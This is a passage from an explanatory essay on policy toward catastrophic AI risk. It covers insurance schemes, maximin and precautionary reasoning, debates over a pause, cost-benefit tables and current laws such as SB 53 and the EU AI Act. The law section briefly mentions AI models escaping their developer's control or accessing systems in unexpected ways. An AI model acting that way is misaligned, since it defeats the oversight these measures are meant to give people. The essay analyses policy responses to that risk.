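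A risk-based premium for the government's share would be 0.1% of $979.5 billion, or about $980 million a year. If halving the risk also halved the premium, the developer would save about $490 million, almost as much as under the impossible $1 trillion policy. A flat fee would give the developer much less incentive to reduce risk. Trout's example is the American fund for oil spills, which relies on a fixed tax per barrel and gives careful companies no discount.

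The government would have to estimate the probability, and a mistake would be expensive. The right premium would be $98 million if the true risk were 0.01%, and $9.8 billion, nearly everything the company owns, if the risk were 1%. Officials would have some information that private insurers lack, such as the results of secret tests of whether a model can help make weapons. But these tests are better for comparing models than for estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The government could therefore charge riskier developers more with some confidence, but would still be unsure whether the average premium was right.

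CSIS says nuclear accidents are also easier to define. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator, whereas a flawed AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake, and settled only in January 2024. CSIS would therefore define an AI catastrophe in law beforehand and start the program only after collecting better data on AI losses.

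### Paying before an extinction

None of these schemes would pay anything after human extinction, so an insurer could sell cover against it very cheaply. A reader of Reti and Weil objected that the catastrophes people worry about most would leave no courts, no measurements and no industry. Reti and Weil expect the safety standards attached to their bonds to lower the risk of extinction too. They may be right if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also help prevent extinction, but the price of a bond would not reflect the risk of a disaster that left investors with no use for money.

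Under a proposal called "apocalypse insurance," developers would pay people before any catastrophe, rather than after one, for exposing them to a risk of death, as a factory might pay its neighbors for polluting their air. This is compensation for a risk rather than insurance in the usual sense. It is meant to make reckless development too expensive while still allowing projects whose benefits are large enough to cover the payments.

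Suppose a developer's work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the coming year. At $10 million per statistical life, the developer would owe each American $1,000, or $330 billion in total, and the company in the example would have to stop. At a risk of one in a million, it would owe each American $10, or $3.3 billion. People in the rest of the world would also have a claim.

The size of the charge would depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. A charge based on worried forecasters' estimates would end most AI development, while one based on a sceptic's estimate might change little. Supporters have suggested using prediction markets to estimate the probability, but people who bet on extinction could not collect their winnings. Some critics also fear that a government with the power to charge for harms that have not happened could use that power against any activity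 it disliked. Governments already restrict nuclear reactors before they cause accidents, but they have much better evidence about what reactors can do than about what AI can do.

Consent is another difficulty. If the payment is a trade, each person should be free to refuse it, and some people would not accept a serious risk of death at any price. A single refusal could block the technology. A government could set the price for everyone, but the payment would then be a tax rather than a trade. Neither arrangement could compensate future generations.

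Developers might also offer to pay with a share of the wealth that a superintelligence would create. That share could be worth more than any cash payment if the project succeeded, and nothing if it killed everyone. Offering it would cost them little today, so it would do little to discourage a dangerous project.

The charge should also reflect what people gain from AI. In Jones's second model, people would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for much faster growth, though few companies could afford to compensate them for that risk in cash. Someone who expects AI to cure a fatal disease might ask for no payment. But most of the benefits would have to reach the people who bear the risk, and a developer's promise that they will is hard to enforce.

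Sending people cash would not make them safer unless the charge changed what developers did. For a one-in-a-million risk, a government could send each American $10 or spend the same $3.3 billion on safety research, and many people would probably choose the research.

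## Whether tail risks should drive policy now

Rules that delay or forbid AI systems could cost far more than safety research, and the officials who write them have no agreed probability of catastrophe to weigh against that cost. Incident reports, audits and emergency plans are cheap enough to justify even if the risk is very small, and existing laws mostly require only measures like these. The case for licensing or a pause depends on which estimate of the risk is right and how much the delay would achieve.

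### Choosing the best worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. It tells people to find the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

choose a to maximize min_s u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the value of option a if the world turns out to be in state s. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will get you either $100 or shot, and option B will get you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B. If you knew that A had only a one-in-ten-million chance of getting you shot, you might reasonably prefer A, but the rule is meant for people who have no such information.

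John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, thought it suited only situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could suffer something unacceptable under the other options. Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be credible, so that the rule doesn't require guarding against every imaginable disaster.

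AI fits the condition about gains poorly. Sunstein points out that maximin is trivial when safety costs almost nothing, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. But removing the worst AI scenarios would also remove large gains in money, health and safety. He therefore thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses.

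Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That choice is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is someone's life, but foolish if it is a minor inconvenience. The rule would also ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits because it might instead lose $10 million. A society that followed the rule for every hazard of unknown probability could spend all its money on the first few and have none left to prevent a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

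By these standards, maximin supports a duty to report AI accidents, which is a light burden, but not a permanent ban on advanced AI. Past attempts to apply the rule are also a reason for caution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good place to apply it, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

Governments may not need maximin if they can at least put limits on the uncertainty. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall, but breakeven analysis shows that the rule is worth adopting because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. When the range is too wide for breakeven analysis and waiting would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong protection against a genuine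 catastrophe reasonable: "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it."

The precautionary principle is a related idea from environmental law. In the version Applegate describes in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, governments should restrict activities with uncertain but potentially serious consequences until the uncertainty is largely resolved. Under the weaker version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people would object to the weaker version. The stronger one is difficult to apply to AI. Researchers may have to build some advanced systems to learn what they do, so a ban that lasted until the uncertainty was largely resolved might never end.

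### When both choices could end in disaster

Maximin gives no answer if restricting AI and allowing it could both lead to extinction. An unrestricted AI might kill everyone. But if governments restrict AI, an engineered pandemic might kill everyone because nobody had the AI tools to design a vaccine in time, or a less careful country might build the dangerous system first. The worst cases are then equally bad. To choose between the policies, people have to judge which worst case is more likely, and maximin was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

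Another approach is to look for robust policies, which do reasonably well across a wide range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of AI risk and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This matters because a policy that helps when the risk is negligible could still do almost nothing about the danger. Hickman asked what range Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. A policy that is robust for risks of up to 1% may be a poor choice if the range extends to 10%.

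### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

People also disagree about whether deep uncertainty is a reason for caution. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that it isn't in his March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire or the printing press, he wrote, and people were right to go ahead with both. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific future, including extinction, is unlikely. He also suspected that long arguments about the future make people pessimistic because destruction is much easier to describe than a functioning world.

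In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied to Cowen. He argued that Cowen had mistakenly reasoned that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, since the possibilities need not be equally likely.

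Past cases don't settle the matter either. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, wiping them out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander himself estimated the risk at 33%.

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that this was "a gross misrepresentation" and that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI was coming anyway. He thought the United States could not return to a stable past and that, if it held back, China would go ahead. He saw no prospect of international cooperation. He also argued that people cannot make AI much safer until they have seen more of it.

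Alexander is right that ignorance does not make a danger small. But he also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and this rule is inconsistent. A person with no idea what AI will do would have to give 50% each to extinction, great prosperity and little change, which adds up to 150%.

Cowen's better argument is that if nobody can stop AI, governments don't have the option of a pause, however large the risk. This is a serious objection to a pause but not to safety research or audits, which can go on while companies build AI. Cowen supports work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and has funded some of it. He was writing when there was, as he put it, remarkably little panic about AI in Washington. Since then, state governments have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk and the White House has negotiated commitments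 from leading companies, though none of these measures stops AI development.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Supporters of costly action now argue that failing to prevent a catastrophe is worse than adopting an unnecessary rule, because a government can repeal the rule but nobody can reverse an extinction. The Australian Treasury lecture adds that people must pay for prevention early, while the benefits come later and may never be visible. Many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests when Covid arrived, even after outbreaks of SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika.

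Laws also take a long time to pass and come into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. If AI abilities advance as quickly in the next eighteen months as they did in the last eighteen, a government that waits for clear evidence may find that its law takes effect too late.

This is a strong argument for preparing early, but the pandemic comparison makes it look stronger than it is for AI. Health officials knew what a pandemic looked like and that masks and tests would help. A government that acted early on AI could choose the wrong measure.

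The lecture distinguishes two ways for mitigation to work. Let the probability of extinction, δ, depend on the stock of dangerous capability, A, and the stock of defenses, D. The effect of more mitigation, M, is then

dδ/dM = (∂δ/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂δ/∂D)(∂D/∂M).

Mitigation in the first term slows the growth of dangerous capability, for example through licensing or a pause. Mitigation in the second strengthens defenses such as secure software and pandemic monitoring. Much of the political dispute is about whether governments should try to slow dangerous capability at all.

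### What a state may restrict

Narayanan and Kapoor think tail risks mostly should not drive policy now. They argue that when a liberal democracy restricts what its citizens may do, its reasons must not depend on a disputed belief that a reasonable citizen could refuse to accept. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would harm the people and companies that benefit from these models, and a government would have to justify it to them by citing a risk that nobody can estimate reliably.

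In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA, software companies can fix security flaws faster, and hospitals can prepare to operate without the power grid. These measures also protect against criminals, storms and natural diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them would affect so many people.

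Resilience is the easiest policy to defend to someone who doubts the danger. But it works best against harms that leave people able to respond, and it may not be enough against an AI that attacks many systems at once. Governments sometimes restrict a product before people agree that it is dangerous. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, even when nobody has evidence that it is harmful. People disagree partly about whether advanced AI should be treated like a new drug or like ordinary software, and the principle of reasonable rejection does not settle that question.

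### Present harms and large companies

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may consider the subject closed after passing one AI law.

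Other critics worry that safety rules protect large companies from competition. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A government can exempt small companies, as California does, but a small company might then build a dangerous system without oversight. Licensing poses the greatest risk of entrenchment, because established companies can influence the standards that new ones must meet. Incident reporting gives them a much smaller advantage.

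### The case for a halt

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence think catastrophe is likely, not a tail risk, so they want to prevent it rather than weigh how much to insure against it. They argue that if building a superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone, its benefits are irrelevant, because nobody would live to enjoy them. In their view, measures that make disaster slightly less likely would also leave most of the danger in place.

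In March 2023, an open letter called on developers to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. These demands are easy to understand if the risk of extinction is 33%, or even 10%, but someone who thinks it is 0.1% has little reason to accept them.

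A halt would also have to work. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Cowen asked whether this would include data centers in Beijing or Tel Aviv, and whether such attacks would lower existential risk. An attack on a nuclear power could start a war that killed more people than the AI project would have, so a ban imposed by force might not reduce the total risk. A ban that the leading countries agreed on and could verify would avoid most of the danger of war.

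### Which measures pass at which risk

A rough calculation shows how much the expected loss from extinction depends on the size of the risk. At $10 million per statistical life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. The expected loss is then $330 billion if the risk over the next ten years is 0.01%, $33 trillion if it is 1%, and $330 trillion if it is 10%. A measure breaks even if its cost equals the expected loss multiplied by the share of the risk it removes.

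The table is the author's illustration of that share for six measures, and its costs are assumptions rather than estimates from any study. For the cost of the pause, the author assumes that AI would add one percentage point to economic growth, so a year's delay would leave output about 1% lower for ten years.

| Measure | Assumed cost over ten years | How easily a government can undo it | Share to remove at 0.01% risk | At 1% | At 10% |
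|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | Easily | 0.3% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| Incident plans | $2 billion | Easily | 0.6% | 0.006% | 0.0006% |
| Outside audits | $5 billion | Easily | 1.5% | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| Strict liability | $20 billion | Less easily, once courts and insurers have adapted | 6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| Licensing | $300 billion | With difficulty, once companies depend on it | 91% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
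| One-year pause | $3 trillion | The pause can end, but the lost time is gone | Impossible | 9% | 0.9% |

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, reporting, plans and audits are justified even if they have only a small effect. Strict liability is harder to justify, and licensing would have to remove nearly all of the risk. At 1%, licensing needs to remove less than a hundredth of the risk, which seems achievable, while a pause must remove about an eleventh. At 10%, every measure is justified if it reduces the risk even slightly.

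The cheapest measures may be worth taking even if we ignore the risk of extinction. If incident reporting lowered the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, it would save $1 billion on average and pay for itself.

The pause is the most sensitive to what the calculation leaves out. If a successful AI would soon end most deaths from disease, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. That is 70% of a 1% risk, but only 7% of a 10% risk. Concern for future generations strengthens the case for a pause. If a pause let a less careful developer take the lead, however, it would raise the risk, so even a very high estimate of the danger could not justify it.

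The same assumptions help answer Hickman's question about the range. One way to find a robust policy is to compare each option's regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best option available. Suppose audits would remove 2% of the risk and a pause would remove 10%.

| Actual risk | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from audits | Regret from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.6 billion | None | $2.97 trillion |
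| 1% | $655 billion | None | $355 billion |
| 10% | $30 trillion | $23.4 trillion | None |

If the risk is at most 1%, audits are the robust choice, because they never turn out worse than the alternatives. If it could be 10%, the pause has the smallest maximum regret. Two people who both want a robust policy could therefore disagree about a pause because only one of them considers 10% a credible estimate. Doing nothing is never the best option in either case.

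### What the law already requires

Lawmakers have acted on tail risk without agreeing on its probability. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

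The EU AI Act uses a broader idea, systemic risk, which includes large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| Law or commitment | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
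| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | General-purpose models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the models | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
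| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, monitoring teams, outside audits, board review | Voluntary; first deadlines December 31, 2026 |

The penalties differ widely. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU can also restrict a model's sale, and is the only one of the four with a power close to licensing.

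The White House Accord, signed in September 2026, has no penalties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The article also mentions that federal legislation could follow. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

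*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which directly addresses one possible pathway to catastrophe.

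Outside audits are the Accord's main addition to the state laws, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them. But Stan notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, then release several new models before anyone reports on their safety.

The US government has also scaled back its request for time to test models before release. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.
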